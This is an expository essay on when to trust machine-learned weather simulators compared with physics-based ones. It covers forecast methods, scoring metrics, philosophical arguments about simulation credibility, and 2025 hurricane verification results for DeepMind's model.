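# When to Trust Machine-Learned Simulators That Are Not Built from Physical Laws

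## How physics-based and learned weather models produce a forecast

A simulator is a computer program that takes a description of a system at one moment and calculates how the system will change. Scientists have mostly built simulators of the physical world by writing down theoretical equations for motion or heat and having a computer solve them. Developers of a learned simulator instead fit a very flexible function to records of the system's past behavior and use it to predict the next state, without writing in the equations of motion.

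Physics-based and learned simulators have competed most openly in weather forecasting. Weather centres have forecast by computer simulation since the 1960s, and they find out within days how good each forecast was. Since 2022, several learned models have beaten the best physics-based ones on standard measures of accuracy. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physics-based system is the usual standard for comparison, now also runs a learned model operationally. How far to trust such models matters to forecasters, and also for some proposals in AI safety that rely on learned world models, meaning models of how an environment changes, including in response to an agent's actions.

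### A forecast from physical equations

*What is a realistic forecast?* (Ben-Bouallègue, 2026) traces the basic method of weather forecasting to Bjerknes, who proposed in 1904 that forecasters should first establish the present state of the atmosphere and then use the laws of physics to calculate how it will change. ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System, still works this way. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing weather models, describes its parts.

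Estimating the present state of the atmosphere is hard because instruments sample it unevenly. ECMWF starts with a short forecast from the previous cycle and corrects it with observations from within three hours of the starting time. This process, called data assimilation, produces an "analysis", a best estimate of temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every point of a global grid.

The equations of fluid flow and heat describe a continuous atmosphere, which no computer can store, so modellers replace them with approximate versions that a computer can solve at separate points on a grid (discretisation). In HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, the points lie about 9 km apart. Many processes that affect the weather are smaller than that. A single cloud can fit between the points, yet clouds together move a great deal of heat and water. Modellers therefore add parameterisations,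 simplified formulas that estimate the combined effect of these small processes from the conditions the grid can represent.

The model then computes the state of the atmosphere a short time later, uses the result as its new starting point, and repeats until it reaches day ten. This requires a lot of computation. Rasp and colleagues report that a 15-day run at 9 km spacing takes about 52 minutes on 64 machines with 128 processor cores each.

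The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting state grow until they spoil the forecast, and a single run shows only one possible outcome. ECMWF therefore runs an ensemble, IFS-ENS, which has one control forecast and 50 others. Each of the 50 starts from a slightly different analysis, and random changes to the parameterisations represent the model's own errors. A forecaster can be fairly confident about the coming week if the 50 stay close together throughout it, but should give a range if they scatter. Rasp and colleagues cite estimates that the natural limit of predictability for mid-latitude weather is around 15 days, and that the limit forecasters reach in practice is around 10.

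### A forecast from past data

A learned weather model keeps the first of Bjerknes's steps and replaces the second. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write the replacement in one line:

x(t+Δt) = NN(x(t))

Here x(t) is the state of the whole atmosphere at time t, NN is a neural network, and Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. The state is a very long list of numbers. GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, tracks 227 quantities at each of about a million grid points, according to Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, which makes some 235 million values for a single moment. (GraphCast actually takes in two states, the current one and the one six hours before, and so do several other models.)

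To train the network, its developers give it a past state of the atmosphere, compare its output with the state that followed, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. They repeat this many times. Most models train on about 40 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, or reanalysis. ECMWF made ERA5 by running data assimilation over the historical observations with one fixed version of its physics-based model, so some physics reaches the network through the data. Training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 specialised chips. Once trained, it produces a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip.

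To forecast beyond the first step, the forecaster repeatedly feeds the network's output back in as its next input, a process called a rollout. A physics-based model also advances step by step, though its steps are far shorter, and in both kinds of model each step inherits the errors of the one before. Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Pangu-Weather*, argue that errors can grow faster in a network because no equation limits them.

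Developers have tried several ways to limit the build-up of errors over successive steps. Bi and colleagues, at Huawei, trained four networks, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and combine them to take as few steps as possible. A 31-hour forecast takes one 24-hour step, one 6-hour step and one 1-hour step. Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast first on single six-hour steps and eventually on twelve in a row, each starting from the model's own previous output, so that the training penalised errors that build up over three days. This makes the later days of a forecast more accurate but the early days somewhat less so. To address this trade-off, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *FuXi*, tuned three copies of their network for days 0–5, 5–10 and 10–15, each passing its output to the next.

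Learned models still need a starting state, which at present comes from data assimilation that itself uses a physics-based model. In research comparisons, most learned models start from ERA5, which forecasters could not have in time for a real forecast because its assimilation uses observations from up to nine hours after the forecast's start time. Rasp and colleagues therefore also list versions of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast that start from ECMWF's operational analysis. Learned models replace only the part of physics-based forecasting that moves the weather forward in time.

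### One forecast or a distribution

Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FuXi each produce a single forecast from a given starting state. They are trained to minimise the difference between that forecast and the weather that occurred, so they tend towards a compromise wherever several outcomes are possible. The compromise can score well without looking much like real weather. Users can still build an ensemble from such a model by perturbing its inputs, as they would with a physics-based model. Chen and colleagues did this for FuXi and also perturbed the network's weights.

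Other models learn a range of outcomes from the start. GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. It begins each step with random noise and refines it over several passes into one plausible state of the atmosphere twelve hours later. Running the model fifty times with different noise gives fifty different forecasts, and their spread comes from what the network learned about how uncertain each twelve-hour step is. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023), in *GenCast*, report that the model produces an ensemble of 15-day forecasts in 8 minutes. More recent probabilistic models include FourCastNet 3, from the chip maker Nvidia, and FGN, which *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) tests against GenCast as the benchmark.

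| Model | First described | Length of one step | Longest forecast reported there | Trained to give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | 2022 | 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours | 7 days | one forecast |
| GraphCast | 2022 | 6 hours | 10 days | one forecast |
| FuXi | 2023 | 6 hours | 15 days | one forecast |
| GenCast | 2023 | 12 hours | 15 days | a distribution |

### How forecasters keep score

Most comparisons between models use three scores. The simplest, root mean square error (RMSE), is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, taken over all grid points on the globe and many forecasts. The average gives more weight to points near the equator, because the cells of a latitude-longitude grid shrink towards the poles. RMSE has the same units as the quantity being forecast, so an RMSE of 2 for temperature means the forecast typically misses by about two degrees,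 with large misses counting for more than small ones.

The anomaly correlation coefficient measures how well a forecast predicts departures from the usual weather, so a forecast gets no credit for predicting that January is cold. Rasp and colleagues subtract the climatology, the usual value for that place, day of the year and hour over 1990–2019, from both forecast and outcome, then correlate the two differences. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that only repeats the climatology scores 0. ECMWF considers a forecast's placing of large weather systems no longer useful below 0.6, so researchers often report the lead time at which a model's score falls below that level. For Z500, a measure of the large-scale pressure pattern halfway up through the atmosphere's mass, Chen and colleagues report 9.25 days for HRES and 10.5 for FuXi.

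Neither score can judge a whole ensemble, and for that forecasters use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast and Y is what happened, then

CRPS = E|X − Y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where E stands for the average. The first term is the typical distance between a member of the ensemble and the outcome. The second gives back half the typical distance between two members, so the score does not punish an ensemble merely for spreading out. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 12 degrees. An ensemble whose members all predicted 14 scores 2. A large one with half its members at 10 and half at 14 was just as far off member by member, but it scores 2 − 1 = 1, because it expressed its doubt. Over many forecasts the best possible score goes to the ensemble whose distribution matches the real one. For a single forecast the second term vanishes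 and the CRPS is just the average absolute error.

Rasp and colleagues warn that no set of scores will ever fully describe a good forecast.

### Verification and validation

Engineers usually check a simulation in two ways. They verify it by checking whether the program solves its equations correctly, and they validate it by checking whether those equations, correctly solved, represent the real system well enough for the intended use. A team can verify a simulation of flowing water without any measurements of real water, either by running a case that has a known exact solution or by refining the grid and checking that the answers converge. Meteorologists use "verification" to mean scoring forecasts against what happened, which an engineer would count as part of validation.

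Little in a learned model can be verified in the engineer's sense. Its developers can check that the code runs as designed and that the error fell during training, but they have no independent statement of what the network should compute, so they cannot show that its computation is correct. Ben-Bouallègue, who works at ECMWF, describes the difference as one of logic. The rules in a physics-based model are deduced from theory, whereas those in a learned model are induced from examples and stored in weights (about 37 million in GraphCast) that nobody can read as a theory. Assessing a learned model therefore has to include assessing its rules.

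Physics-based and learned models are less distinct than they look. Ben-Bouallègue points out that modellers also tune the parameters of physics-based models to data, and that a learned model's design and training data involve theoretical choices. Verification, where it is possible, covers only part of the risk, because a program can solve a parameterisation correctly even when the formula itself describes clouds poorly.

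A model without physical equations can still be validated, but in machine learning validation has the narrower meaning of checking performance on data the model did not see in training. Chen and colleagues trained FuXi on data from 1979–2015, kept 2016 and 2017 for validation, and took their final scores from 2018. Testing on unseen years is a good way to detect a network that has only memorised its training data. It is a much weaker test of how the model handles conditions unlike any in that data, because the climate in 2018 was much like that of the years just before it.

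### How expectations changed

Forecasting from past data is older than forecasting from physical equations, but for most of the twentieth century it seemed less promising. According to *The prediction of future from the past* (2012), forecasters before the First World War relied largely on experience and memory of similar weather maps. Richardson, a pioneer of numerical forecasting, criticised this approach and argued for solving the equations. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz later formalised the older approach as the method of analogues: search the records for a day that closely resembles today, and forecast whatever came next. He doubted that it could work well, and a later calculation suggested that finding two matching states over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere would take about 10^30 years of records. Physics-based models were still clearly ahead of early neural networks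 on the 2020 WeatherBench data, as *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) confirms with newer scores. In *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?* (2021), Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues thought it conceivable that physics-based models would one day become obsolete, but wrote that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed" first. In November 2022, Bi and colleagues quoted that line and replied that the breakthrough had come much earlier than expected. Pangu-Weather's five-day error for Z500 was 296.7, against 333.7 for ECMWF's operational forecast and 462.5 for the best earlier network. GraphCast followed within weeks, and FuXi and GenCast the next year. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the 10^30-year estimate was misleading partly because it assumed a search for near-identical days, whereas a network fits a smooth rule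 to all the days at once and can apply what happened in one region to another.

By the end of 2023, it was no longer disputed that a neural network could forecast the weather. A forecaster who relies on a physics-based model can point to equations that physicists have tested in many settings besides the weather, and to evidence that the program solves them. For a learned model, the forecaster has only scores on past years and whatever further tests people devise. The remaining question is what evidence would be enough to trust such a model, and for which uses.

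## The case for trusting models derived from physical laws

One view is that a record of past forecasts can never be enough on its own to justify trusting a simulator. People who hold this view trust a simulator mainly because scientists built it from well-confirmed physical laws, using approximations that have worked before. They treat good forecast scores as a further check on a model they already had reason to believe.

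### Where a simulation gets its credibility

The philosopher Eric Winsberg (2010) supports this view in *Science in the Age of Computer Simulation*, where he traces a simulation's credibility to the theory behind it and to the track record of the techniques modellers use to turn that theory into a program. Philosophers of science had mostly asked how observations confirm a theory. Winsberg points out that a simulation usually begins with a theory scientists already accept, so the program's results are what need justifying.

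*Computer Simulations in Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) lists three features that Winsberg finds in knowledge from simulations. Such knowledge is "downward" because the reasoning runs from accepted theory to a claim about a particular system. It is "motley" because theory alone is not enough to make a forecast, and modellers also need parameterisations, numerical methods, coding tricks and a lot of calibration. It is "autonomous" because scientists tend to run simulations where observations are scarce, so they cannot justify the results just by comparing them with data.

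Autonomy is why a model's origin matters so much. Nobody can compare a projection of the climate in 2100 with the real climate of that year, so any reason to believe it has to come from somewhere else. Winsberg borrows an idea from Ian Hacking, a philosopher who studied laboratory experiments. Hacking noticed that instruments and procedures gain credibility through long use, and can keep it even when the theories around them change. A standard way of putting the atmosphere on a grid can gain credibility in the same way, so a modeller who uses it in a new program already has some reason to trust it. Winsberg does not think this makes simulations automatically reliable.

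There is much less initial reason to trust a learned weather model, because its rules do not come from theory and its techniques have been used in weather forecasting for only a few years. Past scores provide no support in the cases where scientists most need a simulation.

### What derivation provides

The equations of motion and heat are not specific to the weather of the last 40 years. Physicists have tested them in laboratories, engines and oceans, under conditions far more varied than those in any weather archive. A heatwave that breaks every record is outside the range of ERA5, but the air still obeys the same equations, and HRES still solves them. A network trained on ERA5 is not guaranteed to follow those equations outside that range, where its predictions depend on how the fitted function happens to extrapolate.

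When a model derived from physical laws goes wrong, modellers can also look for the part responsible. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, call this component-level understanding. They contrast it with knowing only that a model passed a test, or knowing only which inputs affect its outputs, as most tools for explaining neural networks show. In one of their examples, from 1995, Gleckler and colleagues found that atmospheric models implied the ocean carried heat partly the wrong way, northwards in the Southern Hemisphere. They suspected the models' treatment of how clouds affect sunlight and heat radiation. When they replaced that part of the calculation with observations, the heat flowed towards the poles as it should.

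More recently, the American climate model CESM2 warmed too much in response to greenhouse gases. The fault did not show up in the standard comparison runs, but the model became unstable when researchers simulated the last ice age. When they restored the previous version's formulas for cloud droplets and ice crystals, the model behaved normally. They then found and fixed wrongly specified particle concentrations in the new formulas.

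The remaining benefit is that a physics-based forecast computes wind, pressure, temperature and moisture from one set of linked equations, so they fit together at least approximately. This consistency came up often when Martin and Lin (2026) interviewed 18 forecasters and meteorologists in the United States, eight of whom also build AI models, for *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology*. The head of a private weather company described a workshop where forecasters told a GraphCast researcher that they could not use the model because it lacked physical consistency. The researcher asked which metrics they cared about and offered to optimise for those. The same interviewee mentioned outputs "where it's 80 degrees and two feet of snow".

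Air-quality, ocean and river models take weather forecasts as input, and many assume that those forecasts are physically consistent. An air-quality model uses the forecast winds to move pollution, and if those winds create or destroy air, pollution can pile up where it should not. A flood model has a similar problem if the rain does not match the moisture in the air. Users of these models might not notice, because each field could look reasonable on its own. The head of the weather company wondered whether all these other models would have to become AI models too.

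Several interviewees also doubted that speed would make learned ensembles as useful as physics-based ones. A physics-based model tends to break down in ways that meteorologists recognise. Learned models drift more strangely, and a researcher at the US weather agency described stationary waves that appeared in humidity and pressure with no physical cause, apparently because of the network's structure. Another meteorologist asked what distribution a forecaster would be sampling from by running such a model thousands of times. (The question applies most directly to models like Pangu-Weather, which give one forecast per starting state. GenCast's training does target a distribution, though that does not make its members physically consistent.)

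These impressions come from a small group whom Martin and Lin chose for their contact with AI. They are good evidence of what users need, but they do not measure how often learned forecasts are inconsistent. The group's members also disagreed. A head meteorologist at a technology company said he would rather have pure observations than any physical model, and he valued a fast forecast because it would let him decide sooner.

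### Replacing cloud formulas with neural networks

In *Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?* (2021), the philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh applies the case for physical models to climate projections. She examines climate models in which a neural network replaces only the parameterisation of convection, the rising of warm, moist air that forms many clouds. The rest of each model still solves physical equations, so any weakness she finds should be greater in a model that is entirely a neural network.

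A traditional parameterisation represents clouds indirectly and includes a closure assumption, which is a proposed physical relationship between conditions the grid can represent and the behaviour of clouds inside a grid box. Scientists can test this assumption separately from the model's forecasts. A common one holds that tall clouds form only where the air is unstable. Observations published in 1979 showed that instability decreased as cloud activity increased, which reduced confidence in models that used the assumption. A neural network has no explicit assumption of this kind for scientists to test.

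Kawamleh thinks scientists can improve predictions for conditions they have not seen by representing the underlying processes better and by checking those representations. Detailed cloud models are an example. In 2001 climate scientists could not say whether changes in clouds would add to global warming or offset some of it. By the time of the UN climate panel's fifth assessment report, in the early 2010s, they judged that clouds would probably add to it, and Kawamleh credits models that represented low clouds directly. O'Loughlin and colleagues, who follow this research to the sixth report in 2021, give part of the credit to better formulas for the turbulent layer of air near the ground. In both accounts, scientists reduced disagreement about how clouds would affect warming by studying present-day processes.

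She argues that scientists can use neither method on a neural network and can only check how well its output fits the data. That check is weak because training consists of improving the fit, and weaker still because the network usually learns from the output of a detailed cloud model whose parameters scientists have already adjusted to match observations. A close match could mean that the network has captured how convection works, but it could equally come from these two rounds of fitting.

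Kawamleh's main case is an experiment by Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine from 2018. They trained a nine-layer network on about 140 million samples, roughly a year of output from a model with detailed clouds, and put it into a global climate model in place of the usual formula. The combined model ran stably for years. It reproduced the average climate and its main patterns of variability, and it conserved energy fairly well, although its training did not require this. When the researchers warmed the sea surface, the model still worked at increases of up to 3 degrees Celsius. At 4 degrees, the band of heavy rain near the equator blurred and temperatures were badly wrong, especially in the stratosphere. Kawamleh concludes that the network had matched its training data without learning the physics.

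Kawamleh lists four studies of machine-learned parameterisations from 2018 to 2020 and reports that none of them generalised. The sample is small and early, and one of the four studies used networks trained on Lorenz's simplified equations, not on clouds. Kawamleh attributes the failures to the lack of any representation of the process being modelled, but a flexible function can fail outside its training data for other reasons, and none of the studies she describes distinguishes between these explanations.

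O'Loughlin and colleagues describe work by Beucler and colleagues, who trained three networks to stand in for convection on a simulated planet covered by ocean. One had no physical constraints, one was penalized during training for violating conservation of energy and water, and one had those laws built into its layers so that it could not violate them. The unconstrained network was the most accurate in the climate it had trained on, but the other two were more accurate in a climate 4 degrees warmer. There, the unconstrained network's average violation of the conservation laws rose from about 458 to about 300,000 (in squared units of energy flow, with wide variation around both averages), while that of the network with built-in laws stayed near zero.

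This is good evidence for part of the physical view, since the model that scored best on familiar conditions was the wrong choice for a warmer world. It is weaker evidence for Kawamleh's own thesis. Conservation laws do not describe how a cloud forms, and the two constrained networks generalised better than the third even though they represented clouds no more than it did. Physical constraints may give much of the protection that she attributes to representing the process.

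### Tuning, useful falsehoods and opacity

Theory and observation leave the values of many cloud parameters uncertain, so modellers tune physics-based models by choosing values that make the output resemble the past climate. Kawamleh accepts that this makes a good match weaker evidence, and that a model tuned to the past may do worse in a different future. The parameterisation of convection is also the largest source of disagreement between climate models. Her objection to neural networks therefore also applies to the models she prefers, though less strongly, because they have far fewer adjustable numbers and scientists can separately test the formulas that contain them.

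Physical models can also work when some of their assumptions are false. A shock wave in a gas is much thinner than the cells of any practical grid, and a program that tries to compute the sudden jump tends to produce false oscillations. Modellers therefore add artificial viscosity, an invented stickiness that no real fluid has, to spread the shock over several cells. Winsberg uses the case to show that a technique can be reliable without being even approximately true.

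If so, derivation from physical laws is not the only reason to trust a model, and people might in time come to trust neural networks as they did artificial viscosity, because they work in many settings. A defender of physical models can reply that modellers know what artificial viscosity distorts and roughly where. Nobody can similarly list the false assumptions in GraphCast's 37 million weights, and more years of good forecasts would not reveal them.

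The philosophers John Symons and Ramón Alvarado question whether trust in a theory carries over to a program at all. They were answering the argument that people may rely on simulations by default, much as they rely on testimony, because reliable experts and methods support them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they reply that nobody trusts a person to do mathematics well just because the rules of mathematics are sound. People want evidence about the person, and a simulation likewise needs evidence of its own. This objection does little to weaken Winsberg's view, since he never thought trust carried over automatically. It is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the equations alone, because it means that HRES also needs its long record of checked forecasts.

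Climate models are also large, and their components affect one another so much that their separate effects do not add up to the behavior of the whole. Philosophers call this "fuzzy modularity." O'Loughlin and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to fully explain a result such as a model's overall warming, and that models sometimes get the right answer for the wrong reasons. A serious fault in CESM2 also went undetected in the standard runs and was found only in a simulation of the ice age.

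Developers of learned models can sometimes trace errors too. An early version of FourCastNet became unstable in forecasts longer than about ten days. Its developers suspected the network's Fourier transform, a mathematical operation that treats the globe as a flat sheet whose opposite edges join up, and so handles the poles badly. They replaced it with a version designed for a sphere, and the new model stayed stable for up to a year. The developers could trace this error to one component of the network, but people had designed that component and knew its purpose. A fault in the learned weights would have been much harder to find.

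Models derived from physical laws still have a real advantage, but its size depends on the use. It is strongest for the large-scale motions that the grid resolves, where the models solve well-tested equations. For clouds and other small-scale processes, the models rely on tuned formulas, so the advantage is much weaker. It also matters less for tomorrow's temperature, which forecasters can check tomorrow, than for a climate that nobody has observed. Wendy Parker, a philosopher who argues that scientists should judge simulations by their intended use, adds that Winsberg's account suits fields with an established theory to start from. The account offers little help with simulations of how people behave, where no such theory exists.

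### What would change a defender's mind

More good scores of the usual kind would not show that a network has learned how the atmosphere works. Parker argues that a simulation's result supports a hypothesis only if the simulation would probably have given a different result if the hypothesis were false. A good score on 2018 data is weak evidence by that standard, because a network that had learned only the patterns of the recent climate would probably score well too.

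A defender would want tests that such a network would fail, most obviously simulating a climate several degrees warmer than the training data and forecasting weather beyond anything on record. On Kawamleh's argument, success would need to hold across different networks and different kinds of change, since Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine's model coped with 3 degrees of warming but failed at 4. Forecasters like those at the workshop would want air-quality and flood models to give results as good as they do now when run on learned forecasts without special corrections.

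Defenders would disagree about whether passing these tests is enough. O'Loughlin and colleagues see more reason to trust a network whose structure forces it to conserve energy than one that learned to do so through a penalty, even when both perform well, because only the first is certain to conserve energy in untested conditions. Someone who agrees would want to know which part of a network produced its success before relying on it to project the climate of 2100.

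## The case for trusting models with a verified forecast record

A second view is that a simulator deserves trust if its forecasts keep coming true, even when nobody can say which part of it produces the success. An explanation would be welcome but isn't necessary. Supporters can point out that trust in physics-based models such as HRES also depends on a record of checked forecasts.

### Reliability without understanding

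In 2018 the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed this view into a theory they call computational reliabilism. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) applies it to machine learning. According to the theory, a belief about a result is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation, even if the person who holds it does not understand the simulation. Someone who reads the temperature off a good thermometer has a justified belief about it without knowing why the liquid rises. On this theory, a forecaster who uses a reliable neural network is in the same position.

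The theory addresses a problem that the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to a person who does not know every step that affects whether its result is right. GraphCast is opaque to everyone, but so is the physics-based model HRES, which does far more arithmetic than anyone could follow. A rule against trusting opaque processes would therefore exclude its forecasts too.

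Durán and Formanek use "reliable" to mean more than being right often enough. Their indicators of reliability include verification and validation, checks that results hold up when the set-up changes, the history of successful and failed uses, and expert knowledge. Developers can verify very little of a learned weather model, and experts cannot inspect how it reaches its forecasts, so most of the support for its reliability has to come from validation and its history of use.

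Buijsman and Durán acknowledge that the theory does not explain how to combine the indicators, or over what range of conditions a reliable model stays reliable. They also describe a looser standard from the philosopher Claus Beisbart, who thinks people may believe a simulation if they have good reason to think the program works as intended. Whether a network meets this standard depends on what its developers intended. They can easily show that it predicts a set of test years accurately, but that is little evidence that it will predict next year's storms. Symons and Alvarado set a stricter standard than either theory. They think trust in a simulation should rest on evidence, good engineering and established theory together, and a learned model has little established theory behind it.

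### From testing to operations

Forecasts issued before anyone knows the outcome make the most convincing record. Developers who test a model on past years can choose, even unintentionally, a design that happens to suit those years. A live forecast also has to start from the data available at the time and arrive early enough to be useful.

ECMWF runs a learned model called AIFS alongside its physics-based one. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* describes a model with the same training set-up as the operational AIFS. This model predicts the paths of tropical cyclones (the general name for hurricanes and typhoons) much better than it did at earlier stages of training, but it greatly underestimates their strength, which the physics-based model predicts better. The researchers traced much of the problem to the last stage of training, when the network is trained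 on long rollouts. A version without that stage kept most of the gain on paths and predicted strength better than the physics-based model at lead times beyond 36 hours.

In ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, researchers left AIFS unchanged and trained a second system to predict its errors from the forecast conditions around the storm. On 2025 storms not used in training, the corrected forecasts of wind and central pressure were about as good as those of the leading models. But a forecaster who had looked only at AIFS's record on storm paths would not have known how poorly it predicted storm strength. A supporter of the second view can accept this and judge each quantity by its own record.

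The US weather agency, NOAA, has built two learned counterparts to its physics-based Global Forecast System (GFS), one that gives a single forecast and one that gives an ensemble. In *NOAA Updates on Science and Technology*, a set of slides from NOAA's National Hurricane Center (NHC), Hogsett and Santos describe the single-forecast version as promising for predicting the paths of Atlantic storms. NHC planned to keep evaluating it during the 2026 season.

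NHC, which issues the official US forecasts for hurricanes in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, moved fastest with a model from Google DeepMind. Hogsett and Santos describe a formal cooperation agreement under which the two organisations work together on training data, accuracy checks and forecast delivery. In June 2025 NHC's director, Michael Brennan, told FOX Weather that the season would be a year for taking in and evaluating AI models (*Bryan Norcross discusses how AI will become critical forecasting tool*, 2025). NHC had not yet included them in its consensus forecasts, which combine the results of several models. Dan Brown, who heads NHC's operations, told the news agency AFP that it began using AI models in operations later that month and added DeepMind's to some of its consensus forecasts in 2026 (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, The Straits Times,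 2026).

Some consensus methods give models more influence if they have performed better in the past. One of them, HCCA, also tries to correct the models' usual biases. Its calculation does not depend on how a model works. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett says that combining the two kinds of model also helps forecasters see the full range of what could happen, because the two kinds make different types of error. Different errors may also partly cancel in an average.

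### The 2025 hurricane season

NHC has measured the accuracy of its own forecasts for decades. Every six hours during a storm, it forecasts the position of the storm's centre and its strongest sustained wind for 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, staff compare these forecasts with the "best track", their reconstruction of each storm's positions and wind speeds. The track error is the distance between the forecast and best-track positions, and the intensity error is the difference in wind speed.

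The final report on 2025 in *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) was the first to cover a season in which NHC used AI weather models in real time. The table below gives its average errors, in nautical miles (1.85 km each) for track and knots for intensity. Within each basin, the report scores every model on the same set of forecasts. The physics-based model is ECMWF's in the track rows and a version of HAFS, a US model designed for hurricanes, in the intensity rows.

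| Average error in 2025 | Forecast | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track | DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| | NHC official | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| | Physics-based (ECMWF) | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
| Eastern Pacific track | DeepMind | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 87.3 |
| | NHC official | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 111.9 |
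| | Physics-based (ECMWF) | 35.1 | 54.0 | 71.0 | 99.8 | 136.1 |
| Atlantic intensity | DeepMind | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| | NHC official | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| | Physics-based (HAFS) | 10.7 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 21.8 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity | DeepMind | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| | NHC official | 7.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
| | Physics-based (HAFS) | 10.6 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 12.0 |

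DeepMind's model had the most accurate track forecasts. Its three-day error in the Atlantic was 18% smaller than that of the official forecast and 35% smaller than that of ECMWF's physics-based model, though by day five all three had similar errors. In the eastern Pacific it stayed ahead through day five. Its intensity forecasts in the Atlantic were roughly as accurate as the official forecast, while ECMWF's physics-based model had little or no skill there. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was more accurate on intensity than DeepMind's model at every lead time, and so was HAFS at four and five days.

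To judge how difficult a season was, NHC also runs a simple statistical forecast that uses only a storm's recent behaviour and the habits of past storms. It knows nothing about the current state of the atmosphere. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast reduces the error of this baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

For three-day Atlantic tracks, the baseline error was 293.5 nautical miles, so DeepMind's skill was about 77% and the official forecast's about 72%. The baseline's intensity errors were up to 90% larger in 2025 than in the previous five years, which suggests that DeepMind achieved its intensity results in a year when storm strength was unusually hard to predict.

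The record is still short. The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because DeepMind's model was not yet available. The three-day Atlantic figures rest on 103 forecasts from only about eleven storms. NHC issued these forecasts six hours apart, so many describe nearly the same situation. The official forecast was also not fully independent of DeepMind's model, because NHC forecasters could look at the model's output when it arrived in time.

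One season is also a poor guide to which model will be best in the next. Cangialosi's *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do* shows that the most accurate model for five-day Atlantic tracks has often changed from year to year since 2001. ECMWF's physics-based model was the best individual model for Atlantic tracks when averaged over 2023–2025. DeepMind's model does not yet have three years of live forecasts to average.

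### Melissa and Isaias

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 as a Category 5 storm, the highest category. It was among the most intense Atlantic hurricanes on record, with peak winds of about 185 mph and a lowest central pressure of 892 millibars, according to WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026). It strengthened very quickly, which physics-based models have long had trouble predicting. The National Hurricane Center gave almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. Freedman (2025) reports in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* that forecasters said at the time that DeepMind's model had made them more confident.

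Brennan says in WeatherNation's *Atlantic Hurricane Season Closes Near Normal* that the official intensity forecasts for Melissa still beat every model at nearly every lead time. The official track forecast issued four days before landfall was off by only about 13 miles. Melissa is good evidence that experienced forecasters can make use of a learned model, but not that the model would have been enough without them.

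Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, in early October 2026 as a Category 2 storm. Conventional models first predicted that it would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, as KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports. An error like that can lead the wrong state to prepare for a hurricane. Brown told AFP that AI models seem good at quickly predicting shifts in the complex wind patterns that steer storms. However, DeepMind's model predicted intensity less accurately than NHC's blended forecast.

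Isaias was the first Atlantic hurricane of 2026, and the season runs until the end of November. NHC published its final figures for 2025 in March 2026, so there is not yet a comparable record for 2026.

### A gain of about one day

In August 2026 DeepMind and its partners published a paper on the model in *Nature*. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) gives the company's account of the work. The developers trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 past cyclones, then tested it on storms from 2023 and 2024. On average, it predicted a storm's path, strength and wind field three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead. DeepMind compares this gain to about a decade of ordinary progress.

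The live results from 2025 offer a rough check on this claim. In the Atlantic, the model's average track error at three days (66.5 nautical miles) was almost the same as that of ECMWF's physics-based model at two days (65.2), which fits a gain of one day. At five days there was no gain. In the eastern Pacific, the model's four-day error was close to the ECMWF model's two-day error, a gain of nearly two days. The gain therefore varied a lot by region and lead time, which an average does not show.

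The gain is smaller when the model is compared with the official forecasts the public already received. NHC's Atlantic track forecasts had an average error of 62.2 nautical miles at 60 hours, slightly less than DeepMind's at 72 hours, so by that measure the model was less than half a day ahead.

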